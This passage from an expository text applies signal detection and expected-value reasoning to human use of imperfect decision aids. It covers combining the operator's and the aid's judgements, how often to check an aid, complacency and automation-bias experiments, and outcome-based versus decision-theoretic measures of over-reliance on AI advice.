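For this aid, the threshold after "no crack" is always about 177 times the threshold after "crack", whatever the losses or the base rate. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) point out in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that the best separation between the two thresholds depends only on how informative the aid's answers are. Two operators with very different skills, or very different views about how bad a miss is, should therefore change their thresholds by the same factor when the aid's answer changes.

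### Using the aid's score

A yes-or-no answer hides whether the aid's decision was clear-cut or marginal. If the aid displays its score, the operator can use that too. Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, worked out the best detection performance that a group of judges can achieve, given how sensitive each of them is. For an operator and an aid with independent errors, the best method is to add up the two scores after multiplying each by its owner's d′. This is optimal weighting, and the pair's sensitivity is then

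√(operator's d′² + aid's d′²)

The aid in the example has a d′ of about 2.95, so the pair has a d′ of 3.57 and judges 96.3% of welds correctly. (Bartlett and McCarley's experiments used a slightly better aid, with a d′ of 3, which would raise this to 96.4%.) The inspector can therefore add 3.3 percentage points to the aid's accuracy when the aid shows its score, compared with 1.7 when it shows only its answer.

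An operator who doesn't know the right weights can simply give both scores the same weight. Under uniform weighting, the pair's sensitivity is

(operator's d′ + aid's d′) / √2

In the example, uniform weighting gives a d′ of 3.50, and the pair is right on 96.0% of welds, so hardly anything is lost. But if one judge's d′ is less than about 41% of the other's, averaging their scores is worse than using the better judge's score alone.

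Bartlett and McCarley suggest an even simpler rule, with no averaging, in which a person follows the aid when its score is far from its cutoff and their own judgement otherwise. With the best switching point, the inspector would rely on their own judgement for the 16% of welds whose scores were closest to the cutoff. The inspector and the aid together would be right on 95.4% of welds, more than the shifting-cutoff model can achieve with bare answers.

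### Cruder ways to settle a disagreement

Some strategies ignore the strength of the evidence on both sides. In the coin-flip strategy, the operator forms their own opinion, keeps it if the aid agrees, and picks one of the two answers at random if it doesn't. In another strategy, when the two disagree, the operator defers to the aid with a probability equal to its reliability. An inspector whose aid is 93% reliable would side with it in 93% of disagreements, which is worse than siding with it every time.

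If the operator defers to the aid with a fixed probability when the two disagree, the pair's accuracy falls between the operator's and the aid's. It can't exceed the better of the two, because the operator is no more likely to be right when they overrule the aid than when they defer to it. In the shifting-cutoff model, the pair does better because the operator overrules the aid only when their own evidence is strong.

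Another strategy is to report the event whenever either judge does. The table compares all these strategies for the weld inspector, using h for hit rates and R for the aid's reliability. Substituting false alarm rates for h in the hit rate formulas gives the pair's false alarm rate.

| Strategy | Performance of the pair | d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | d′ = √(operator's d′² + aid's d′²) | 3.57 | 96.3% |
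| Uniform weighting | d′ = (operator's d′ + aid's d′) / √2 | 3.50 | 96.0% |
| Optimal shifting cutoff | Hit rate as given above | 3.23 | 94.7% |
| Best-decides rule | d′ = the larger of the two | 2.95 | 93.0% |
| Deferring at the aid's reliability | Hit rate = R × aid's h + (1 − R) × operator's h | 2.86 | 92.4% |
| Reporting if either does | Hit rate = 1 − (1 − operator's h) × (1 − aid's h) | 3.07 | 88.6% |
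| Coin flip | Hit rate = (operator's h + aid's h) / 2 | 2.41 | 88.6% |

Reporting a crack if either judge does gives a higher d′ than the best-decides rule but gets fewer welds right. It catches 98.9% of cracks and raises false alarms on 22% of sound welds, which is a poor balance if the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the rule's expected loss is within 2% of the optimal shifting cutoff's. An inspector who cares mainly about misses could therefore use this rule without calculating the shifting cutoff. Reporting an event only if both judges do suits tasks in which false alarms do more harm than misses.

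The best-decides rule is a modest standard, but the participants in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments fell short even of that.

### Giving the aid the wrong weight

The shifting-cutoff model assumes that the operator knows how good the aid is. Meyer and Kuchar examined what happens when operators move their cutoff too little or too far. An operator who hardly moves it performs as if they had no aid, and one who moves it very far performs like the aid alone. The operator and aid together outperform either one alone only within a limited range between these extremes.

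The next table shows this for the weld inspector with the 93% aid and with a much weaker aid that is right 70% of the time.

| How far the inspector moves the cutoff | Correct with 93% aid | Correct with 70% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Half the optimal distance | 92.8% | 85.6% |
| The optimal distance | 94.7% | 86.1% |
| Twice the optimal distance | 93.4% | 84.6% |
| Three times the optimal distance | 93.0% | 81.0% |
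| Always follows the aid | 93.0% | 70.0% |

The right-hand column shows that an aid much less accurate than the operator can still be useful. An inspector who is right 84% of the time gains two percentage points by treating the aid's answer as evidence worth 2.3 to 1. But the inspector could lose more by using the aid than they could gain. If they move the cutoff three times as far as they should, they do worse than without the aid.

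With the better aid, the danger is moving the cutoff too little. An inspector who moves it half the optimal distance gets 92.8% of welds right, slightly fewer than if they copied the aid without looking at the welds. One who moves it twice the optimal distance still does better than the aid. An operator who is unsure how far to move the cutoff should therefore lean towards whichever is more accurate, the aid or their own judgement.

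Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the most that a yes-or-no aid can add if both the operator and the aid use the cutoffs that are best for the pair. Two judges with a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the operator has a d′ of 1 and the aid only 0.5, the pair reaches 1.08, and if the aid has a d′ of 2, the pair reaches 2.06, hardly more than the aid alone. They offer an approximate formula for this maximum:

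√(operator's d′² + aid's d′² − 0.3 × operator's d′ × aid's d′)

For the weld inspector it gives 3.31, slightly above the exact figure of 3.23. The gain is greatest when the two judges are about equally sensitive. When their sensitivities differ widely, the gain is so small that a slight error in weighting can cancel it, and Meyer and Kuchar warn that the better judge alone may then outperform the pair. They add that an aid that contributes little accuracy may still help the operator keep track of what is going on.

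### When both judges make the same mistakes

All these figures depend on the assumption that the inspector and the aid make errors independently. That is plausible if one uses X-rays and the other ultrasound. If both worked from the same X-ray image, a bad exposure could mislead both, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors in the two judges' evidence, among welds that are all cracked or all sound. The best possible sensitivity of the pair, if the aid displays its score, is then

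√((operator's d′² + aid's d′² − 2ρ × operator's d′ × aid's d′) / (1 − ρ²))

With ρ = 0 this is the formula for optimal weighting, and the pair is right on 96.3% of welds. With ρ = 0.25 it is right on 94.7%, and with ρ = 0.5 on 93.4%. At about ρ = 0.68, which is the inspector's d′ divided by the aid's, the inspector adds nothing. Above that point the formula gives rising sensitivity again, but only if the inspector can cancel the shared error by subtracting their own impression from the aid's score, which people seem unlikely to manage by eye.

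An operator who doesn't notice the correlation may lose all the benefit of combining. Suppose ρ is 0.5, the aid gives only yes-or-no answers, and the inspector uses the cutoffs that would be best if the errors were independent. Over 10,000 welds, they correct only 55 of the aid's errors, compared with 269 before, and change 62 of its correct answers to wrong ones, so they would do slightly better by always following the aid. When the aid is wrong, the inspector's image is usually misleading too, so they rarely see strong evidence against a wrong answer.

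Meyer and Kuchar note that operators and aids often receive correlated information, so the benefits they calculated are probably too high. Lehner and colleagues suggest that building an aid to imitate human experts may be a mistake, because it will tend to succeed and fail on the same problems as its users. They describe the loss as small, but they compare a user who is 40% accurate when errors are independent with one who is 60% accurate when errors are correlated. If the user is 40% accurate in both cases, the pair's accuracy falls from 66% when errors are independent to 61% when the user solves only problems that the aid also solves.

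A buyer should therefore ask which welds an aid gets wrong as well as how many. If the errors of the 93% aid have a correlation of 0.5 with the inspector's, a less accurate aid with independent errors could be the better purchase. An aid that was right on 89% of welds could bring the joint accuracy of inspector and aid to 94.3%, compared with 93.4% for the more accurate aid.

### Setting the aid's cutoff for the pair

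Designers usually choose the cutoff that gives the aid the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the operator and the aid as two detectors with partly correlated noise, and found that this cutoff is not the best for the two together.

The weld example shows why. Suppose again that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and that errors are independent. If the aid worked alone, its best cutoff would catch 98.8% of cracks and raise false alarms on 24% of sound welds. If an inspector also examines every weld and adjusts optimally to the aid's answers, the aid's best cutoff catches 97.6% of cracks and raises false alarms on 16% of sound welds. The aid misses twice as many cracks at this cutoff, but the inspector finds about two thirds of those, and the aid's alarms are stronger evidence of a crack. The pair's expected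 loss is about 5% lower than with the cutoff that is best for the aid alone.

The opposite change can be right if the inspector examines only the welds that the aid flags. The inspector can then reject false alarms, but nobody can catch the aid's misses. So even if the two errors are equally bad, the aid should flag more welds than it would if it worked alone, with a false alarm rate of about 10% instead of 7%.

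These improvements are small because the imaginary inspector adjusts perfectly to any setting and never tires. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could achieve large gains by considering the operator's workload when setting the aid's cutoff. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, give the example of a smoke alarm that reacts to the faintest trace of smoke. It may cause so many false alarms that people learn to ignore it and miss more fires than they would with a less sensitive alarm. In a mammogram study they cite, raising the rate of false prompts also made readers miss more possible cancers in areas without a prompt.

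Because these effects depend on the person, the best cutoff may differ between users of the same aid. Gadala and colleagues describe two plausible theories with opposite implications for collision warnings in cars. Novice drivers miss many dangers, so they may need a more sensitive warning than experts. But novices may also brake sharply at false alarms that an expert would ignore, in which case they need a less sensitive one. Which effect is stronger may even change with the weather, so Gadala and colleagues argue that designers have to test each aid with its actual users.

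The researchers tested the general idea on 47 people who corrected spelling errors in passages of text. They measured each person's spelling ability and used a simulated spell-checker that highlighted suspected errors at different alerting thresholds. The threshold that led to fewer errors depended on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the passage. Among the better spellers, the more sensitive threshold reduced errors by 30% on the easier passages. The size and direction of such effects will differ in other tasks, and correcting spelling is very different from flying an aircraft or treating patients, but the result counts against the idea that each aid has a single best setting.

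Letting operators choose the aid's threshold would not necessarily solve the problem. Participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the threshold with which they had done better. Gadala and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who could adjust an aid's threshold moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

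## How closely to watch an aid that is usually right

The weld inspector looked at every image before weighing it against the aid's answer. But checking takes time, and when an aid is usually right, most checks only confirm its answer. The operator must decide which of the aid's outputs to check or, if the aid runs continuously, how often to check it.

A check prevents a loss only if the aid is wrong and the check reveals the error. Let q be the chance that the aid is wrong, d the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L the loss that catching it avoids, and k the cost of the check, including whatever else the operator could have done with the time. The operator should check when

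q × d × L > k

Suppose a check costs 5 and catches 80% of errors, and each error caught avoids a loss of 500. If the aid is wrong in 2% of cases, a check avoids an expected loss of 8, so it is worth making. At an error rate of 1%, the expected loss avoided is only 4, which is less than the cost of the check. The break-even point is an error rate of 1.25%.

Checks can also do harm, because an operator who misreads the evidence may overturn a correct output. If w is the chance of this when the aid is right, and M is the resulting loss, the operator should check when

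q × d × L > k + (1 − q) × w × M

When w is 5% and M is 100, a check is no longer worthwhile at an error rate of 2%, because the break-even point rises to about 2.5%. At an error rate of 1%, even a free check would do more harm than good.

The relevant q is the chance that this particular output is wrong. In the simulated explosives system described earlier, q was 40% for an alarm and about 3.5% for a "clear" verdict. A false alarm causes a needless search, while a wrong "clear" verdict lets explosives through. When both checks take the same effort and catch errors equally well, checking a "clear" verdict is worth more than checking an alarm if a missed explosive is more than about 11 times as bad as a needless search.

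### Why better aids can lead to more missed errors

In the first example, the operator should stop checking once the aid's error rate falls from 2% to 1%. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases and leaves out the harm from overturning correct outputs.

| Aid's error rate and operator's policy | Errors missed | Cost of checks | Loss from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, checks everything | 40 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 70,000 |
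| 1%, checks everything | 20 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| 1%, checks nothing | 100 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

With the better aid, the best policy is to stop watching it, even though missed errors rise from 40 to 100. Someone who looked only at the errors would wrongly conclude that the operator had become careless.

Something similar happens when the operator watches a continuous process. If they look every T hours, looking costs k/T per hour. Suppose faults occur at an average rate of λ per hour and each does harm at a rate of c per hour until somebody notices it. A fault will go unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the total expected cost per hour is

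k/T + λ × c × T/2

The total expected cost is lowest when T = √(2k / (λ × c)). If a look costs 5, a fault does 1,000 worth of harm per hour, and there is one fault per 1,000 hours, the operator should look about every 3.2 hours. If faults become 100 times rarer, the best interval is about 32 hours. The average fault then goes unnoticed for 16 hours instead of 1.6, although the total expected cost falls by 90%. The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, which is a poor description of a ship such as the *Royal Majesty* drifting towards a shoal.

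Operators usually have several instruments to watch and can't look at all of them as often as they would like. If every look takes the same time, the best way to divide a fixed number of looks is in proportion to the square root of each instrument's λ × c. If one instrument's faults are four times as common as another's and equally harmful, it should get twice as many looks. However the looks are divided, a brief fault may come and go while the operator is looking elsewhere.

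### What counts as complacency

Aviation researchers have often blamed missed failures on complacency. A 1976 coding manual for NASA's database of aviation incidents defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition leaves open how an investigator should tell whether the assumption was unjustified. A pilot whose instruments have worked for years has good reason to expect them to work today.

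Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed signal is not evidence of complacency, since even an operator who samples the instruments at the best possible rate will miss some. To judge complacency, researchers have to work out the optimal rate and compare the operator's actual rate with it. In Moray and Inagaki's terms, an operator who samples less often than the optimum is complacent, one who samples more often is sceptical, and sampling at the optimal rate is "eutactic".

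Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) adopted this condition in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They call an operator complacent if the operator monitors an automated system less often than some standard or optimal rate and this has an observable effect on performance. The words "standard or" make the condition easier to apply, because an employer's rule or an experimenter's instructions can provide a standard. But an operator who breaks a rule that requires too much checking may be complacent by that standard without being irrational.

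### Watching gauges while flying

The best-known experiments on complacency came before this argument. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation. An early report on the first experiment, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes 24 adults doing three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to maintain the right levels, and monitored four gauges with the help of an aid.

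Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, the pointer of one gauge shifted from its normal position. The aid usually detected the malfunction, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When the aid failed, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. If the participant did not respond within ten seconds, the gauge returned to normal by itself.

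The aid's reliability stayed constant for 12 of the 24 participants. For six of these participants, it handled 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each block (87.5%), and for the other six it handled nine (56.25%). For the remaining 12, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed 12 blocks over four sessions, and the aid stopped working altogether in the last two blocks.

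The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block participants with a constant aid caught significantly fewer of its failures than those with a varying aid. The varying group was catching more than 80% after the fourth block. When the aid stopped working, participants with a constant aid improved but did not catch up with the varying group. Surprisingly, those whose constant aid missed seven malfunctions per block did not differ significantly from those whose aid missed two.

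The other 1993 experiment removed the joystick and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, participants detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the aid's reliability was constant or varied.

### Were the participants wrong to look away?

The experiment with a single task fits the checking rule well. People with nothing else to do lose almost nothing by looking at the gauges, so they should look even if the aid seldom fails. The result also rules out the idea that a steady aid makes people unable to notice faults. But it can't show that participants with three tasks looked too rarely, because each look at the gauges took their attention from the joystick and the fuel.

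The experimenters had also told participants to focus on those two tasks while still supervising the aid. They didn't say how much worse the flying could get in exchange for catching one more gauge fault. Without knowing that, nobody can calculate how often participants should have looked, so the missed failures alone don't show complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense.

Each malfunction lasted ten seconds, so a participant could catch nearly all of them by looking about 60 times per block. Two of those 60 looks would reveal a failure with the better constant aid, and seven would with the worse one. Looking this often is worthwhile if catching one failure justifies the effort of more than 30 looks with the better aid, or more than about nine with the worse one.

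During its bad blocks, the varying aid also missed seven malfunctions. Its users therefore faced the same odds as the people whose aid was always bad, yet they caught far more failures. The people with the constantly bad aid should have watched more closely if catching a failure was worth more than nine looks, and the people with the varying aid were watching too closely if it was worth less. Assuming both groups valued looks and failures the same way, at least one group didn't watch the optimal amount. The comparison doesn't show which, and it is based on a subgroup of only six people.

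Performance on the other tasks suggests that the constant group was at fault. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues found no significant differences in tracking or fuel management, so the participants who caught more failures don't seem to have done worse at either task. But they may have worked harder, and with so few participants the study could have missed a modest loss.

In another experiment in the 1992 report, automating the gauges or the fuel task improved people's tracking, so looking away from an automated task did have a benefit. But the benefits of automation generally shrank with practice. If practice left participants with more attention to spare, they would have had less reason to neglect the gauges as the four sessions went on, while the gap between the groups was growing.

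The constant group had one excuse, which is that participants saw the pointer return to the centre when they responded correctly but got no feedback when they missed a failure. Someone who rarely looked would see few failures and might conclude that there were few to see. This low estimate of q would justify looking rarely, which would prevent the participant from correcting it. Occasional looks have another benefit when the aid's quality varies, because an operator who finds several failures in a row knows to watch more closely for a while.

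This excuse is weaker once the aid has stopped altogether. A participant used to 14 red lights in ten minutes would go three minutes without one only about 1% of the time, so a long gap was strong evidence of a breakdown. About one look in four would then have revealed a malfunction, compared with one in 30 before. By the checking rule, anyone who noticed the gap should have watched much more closely.

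Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing optimum in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. Its optimal strategy does not depend on the aid's reliability. This can be consistent with the checking rule in a task where malfunctions last ten seconds, although it seems to contradict it. As long as each look is worthwhile, the operator should look about every ten seconds whether the aid misses two malfunctions or seven, because looking more often would reveal nothing extra.

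When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to earlier data, people whose aid was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently. Their monitoring improved over time, however, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring. An operator can depart from the optimum because it takes time to learn how to divide attention well among several tasks.

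### Misses and false alarms draw attention differently

Two aids with the same reliability can require different amounts of watching. An operator has reason to keep looking while an aid is silent if it often misses events, and to check before acting on an alarm if it often raises false ones. Researchers use "reliance", in a narrower sense than usual, to mean depending on an aid's silence, and "compliance" to mean depending on its alarms.

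In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a tracking task while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on course to come within three miles. They had the help of an alert that classified 60 of every 80 aircraft correctly. In the first experiment, it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms. In the second, a lower cutoff changed this to 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

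| | Equal misses and false alarms | Four false alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a conflict when the alert is silent | 29% (10 of 34) | 18% (4 of 22) |
| Chance that an alarm is false | 22% (10 of 46) | 28% (16 of 58) |

The lower cutoff gave pilots less reason to watch the traffic while the alert was silent and more reason to check each alarm. They behaved roughly as the checking rule predicts, complying less readily with alarms and doing better at tracking. They also judged conflicts more accurately.

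Wickens and Colcombe had expected that the interruptions from more alarms might cancel out the benefit to tracking. Interruptions could still do so in real cockpits, where conflicts are much rarer than in their experiments and a low cutoff would produce many more false alarms for each miss it avoided.

### When the aid's cue replaces the search

Complacency concerns how often an operator checks what an aid is doing. In 1996, Mosier and Skitka described a related failure, which they called automation bias, that concerns how the operator uses the aid's advice. The operator relies on the aid's cue instead of searching properly for information, or gives the cue more weight than better information they already have. This can lead to an omission error, in which the operator misses a problem because the aid didn't report it, or a commission error, in which the operator follows a wrong instruction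 from the aid.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to track a target while watching gauges and a map. The students had to respond to 100 events. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The experimenter told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

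On average, aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for unaided students. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Even so, they responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 compared with 83.7. They made about 11 more correct responses than unaided students on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the 12 it didn't.

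Using the aid was therefore better than having none, but using it with more checking might have been better still. The case for checking differs between the two kinds of error. Four of the six unannounced events involved gauges, which stayed in the danger zone for ten seconds. To be sure of catching them, a student would have had to look at the gauges about every ten seconds for 67 minutes, or roughly 100 times for each event caught. It could be sensible to look less often and miss some of those events.

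The commission errors are much harder to defend. Each instruction told the student when to look and which gauge or part of the map to look at. About one instruction in 16 was wrong, so a student who checked them all would have caught an error in about every 16 checks. Each check was also nearly conclusive, because the students knew that the gauges were perfectly accurate. The weld inspector, by contrast, can rationally accept much of an aid's bad advice because the images are ambiguous.

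Excessive faith in the aid's accuracy doesn't explain the errors either. On average, students estimated that 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were. By that estimate, checking was more worthwhile than it really was. Students who thought the aid was less accurate made fewer errors of both kinds, as the rule predicts, but the correlations were moderate.

Skitka found no sign that the students had put the attention they saved to good use. Those with the aid did not track the target significantly better, and they found the experiment just as difficult. They may still have valued small savings in effort that the questionnaire didn't detect. The experiment counted correct responses, but mistakes led to no serious loss.

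### Looking without taking it in

An operator can also check an aid's advice and still follow it when it is wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which readings people opened before they accepted an aid's diagnosis. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, and 42 of them had an aid that diagnosed faults. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the researchers could compare the student's checks with those needed to verify each diagnosis.

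Over three blocks of correct diagnoses, the students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93.5% of the essential ones. They also completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults but 91.1% for the most complex, which took more steps to verify. We would expect both patterns from people who weigh the effort of a check against its benefit.

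After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 aided students followed it, although 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Seven of the students who followed the aid had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong.

The seven students who skipped checks disobeyed the experimenters' instruction to verify each diagnosis before ordering a repair, but following it would not necessarily have given the best expected result. Someone who initially considered every error rate equally likely would, after 18 correct diagnoses, estimate a 5% chance that the next was wrong. If a complete and conclusive check took ten seconds, it would save time on average only if a mistake would waste more than 200 seconds. Whether skipping the check was irrational depends on how much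 harm a wrong repair would do, and a real loss of oxygen would justify far more checking than a delay in a simulation.

The 11 students who opened all the readings have no such defence, because they had already done most of the work of checking. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people in this position either discount information that contradicts the aid or look at it without taking it in. The timings in the first experiment fit the second explanation better. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who followed it spent no longer than usual.

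These students checked often enough, but their checks had a low d in the checking rule. In the example at the start of the section, where the aid is wrong 2% of the time, a check must catch more than half of all errors to be worth making. An operator who opens every reading but barely takes it in would do better to study the readings properly, or to skip the check and use the time for something else.

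## What counts as relying too much or too little

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 18 of the 42 aided students followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Many researchers would say that those 18 relied on the aid too much, simply because the diagnosis was wrong. Under this outcome-based definition, accepting a wrong answer is misuse and rejecting a right one is disuse.

An operator can meet the expected-value norm and still accept many wrong answers from the aid, because whether a choice meets the norm depends on its expected gains and losses, not on its outcome.

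### Misuse and disuse as error rates

The experiment with camouflaged soldiers, reported in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001), used an outcome-based measure. In it, 91 students viewed 226 slides, and those with an aid saw its answer before giving their own. Misuse was the students' error rate on slides where the aid was wrong, and disuse was their error rate on slides where it was right. Misuse averaged 0.27 and disuse 0.13, and misuse was higher at all three levels of the aid's reliability (60%, 75% and 90%).

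Dzindolet and colleagues calculated these error rates using students' confidence ratings, not just the percentage of wrong answers. Each rate is 1 minus the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots hit rates against false alarm rates at every possible cutoff. A rate of 0.27 means, roughly, that given one slide with a soldier and one without, both of which the aid got wrong, a student would rate the empty slide as more likely to contain a soldier 27% of the time.

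This way of measuring misuse can make someone who uses an aid as well as possible look like a heavy misuser. The weld inspector with the 93% aid used its answers as well as anyone could, yet erred on 61.5% of the welds the aid got wrong and 1.1% of those it got right. With confidence ratings and the students' measure, the inspector would score less than 0.001 for disuse but about 0.66 for misuse, far higher than the students.

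Comparing the inspector directly with the students would be unfair because their tasks and aids differ. But we can use the same model to calculate how an ideal student would have scored. For the table, we assume that a student working alone would be right on 75% of slides, and that the aid's errors are independent of the student's and equally common on both kinds of slide.

| How the student uses the aid | Misuse score | Disuse score |
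|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Makes the best use of a 60% aid | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Makes the best use of a 75% aid | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Makes the best use of a 90% aid | 0.91 | less than 0.01 |

An ideal student has a higher misuse score than disuse score with every aid, so the same pattern in real students doesn't show that they relied on the aid too much. The actual averages lie between those of a student who ignores the aid and those of one who makes the best use of the worst aid. In this model, a student who treated the aid as right only 56% of the time would produce these averages. This is a rough inference from averages over three groups, but it suggests that students relied on the aid too little.

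Based on the figures, the aid seems to have influenced the students, since students who ignored it would make errors equally often whether it was right or wrong. But this follows only if the aid's errors did not fall mainly on the hardest slides, where students would have done badly anyway.

Saying that misuse was "more prevalent" can also mislead, because it compares error rates, not numbers of errors. Suppose the scores were ordinary error rates and applied to a student with the 90% aid. Over 226 slides, the student would make about 6 errors on the 23 slides the aid got wrong and about 26 on the 203 it got right. Following the aid every time would reduce the total from about 32 errors to 23.

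Dzindolet and colleagues contrasted this result with experiments in which the aid's answer came only after the student's own. Most students in those experiments later chose to be rewarded for their own performance instead of a better aid's. Dzindolet and colleagues attributed the difference to when the aid's answer appeared. But these students also made a different decision, choosing once for a whole set of trials instead of slide by slide, and the researchers measured it differently. Timing may matter, but this comparison can't isolate its effect.

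### Looking only at disagreements

Outcome-based measures, which judge reliance by whether the advice turned out to be correct, remain common in research on artificial intelligence. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system, and all 22 used such measures. Ten counted accepted wrong answers as over-reliance and rejected right answers as under-reliance. Another ten used a finer method that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, and two classified the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental.

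If a person and an aid independently make the same mistake, the simple count wrongly treats the person as over-reliant. Schemmer and colleagues' method avoids this by recording the person's own answer before showing the aid's. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can infer reliance when the two answers agree, so the method uses only disagreements in which one of them was right. These cases have four possible results, and the table shows how many of each the optimal weld inspector would produce over 10,000 welds.

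| Inspector's own answer | Aid's answer | Inspector's final choice | Name | Welds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance | 269 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | 320 |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance | 1,373 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance | 102 |

Researchers summarise these results in two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice, here 93%. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice, here only 46%. No one with the same eyesight could do better with the aid's yes-or-no answers, even though an inspector who abandons more than half of their right answers when the aid is wrong seems far too deferential. To score 100% on both ratios, the inspector would have to know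 every time whether they or the aid was right.

Raees and Papangelis argue that people who follow a more accurate system in every case may perform better, but are merely complying with it, not relying on it appropriately. Such people show no skill at spotting the system's errors, but under the expected-value norm, anyone who lacks that skill should follow the system in every case.

An airline can still use outcome-based measures to estimate how often its pilots would catch a failing instrument, whether or not anyone could blame them for missing it. Researchers can also use these measures to show that a change to an aid's display has helped. If people make fewer errors both when the aid is right and when it is wrong, the new display is better at any level of reliability, provided that the cases and the balance of misses and false alarms stay the same. If one error rate falls and the other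 rises, researchers have to compare the displays' expected values, which requires knowing how often the aid is wrong and how much harm each error does.

Without that step, the same results can support opposite conclusions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that people with an AI aid often do better than they would alone but worse than the aid would alone. This suggests they should follow it more. But when researchers examine the errors, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

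Suppose an aid is right on 80 of 100 cases. Its user accepts 14 of its 20 wrong answers and rejects 10 of its 80 right ones, so they get 76 cases right. Most of the user's errors come from accepting bad advice, but accepting all the advice would have given 80 right answers. Telling this user to be more sceptical would help only if they could reject more bad advice without rejecting too much good advice.

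### Measuring reliance by expected payoff

Guo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by separating how often people follow an aid from how well they choose when to follow it. They treat the operator as choosing between two recommendations, the aid's and the operator's own first answer. The payoff is the task's score for a correct or incorrect decision.

Suppose another inspector and aid judge 1,000 welds, with one point for each correct decision. They agree on 800 welds and are right on 760 of those. They disagree on the other 200, so exactly one of them is right each time. Of these 200 images, 100 are blurred, and the aid is right on 90 of them. The other 100 are clear, and the inspector is right on 70 of them. Guo and colleagues' definitions apply as follows.

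- The **reliance level** is the probability that the operator follows the aid when the two disagree. An inspector who follows it on 120 of the 200 disagreements has a reliance level of 60%.
- The **rational baseline** is the payoff from the best-decides rule. Always following the aid gives 880 correct welds and always following the inspector gives 840, so the baseline is 880.
- The **rational benchmark** is the expected payoff of an ideal decision maker who sees each case and both recommendations, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks the better one. This decision maker follows the aid on blurred images and the inspector on clear ones, and gets 920 welds right.
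- The **value of rational complementation** is the benchmark minus the baseline, here 40 welds. It is the most that anyone can gain by choosing case by case.

The ideal decision maker follows the aid on 100 of the 200 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 50%. Operators over-rely if their level is higher and under-rely if it is lower.

To divide up an operator's losses, Guo and colleagues add one more quantity, which they call the mis-reliant rational benchmark. This is the best payoff that anyone could achieve at the operator's actual reliance level, by following the aid in the cases where it has the greatest advantage. The two losses are then

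reliance loss = (rational benchmark − best payoff at the operator's reliance level) / value of complementation

discrimination loss = (best payoff at the operator's reliance level − operator's actual payoff) / value of complementation

Reliance loss comes from following the aid too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The next table compares four inspectors who differ only in what they do when they disagree with the aid.

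| When the inspector follows the aid | Reliance level | Correct welds | Best possible at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On all blurred images and no clear ones | 50% | 920 | 920 | 0% | 0% |
| On half the blurred images and half the clear ones | 50% | 860 | 920 | 0% | 150% |
| On all blurred images and 60 clear ones | 80% | 896 | 896 | 60% | 0% |
| Always | 100% | 880 | 880 | 100% | 0% |

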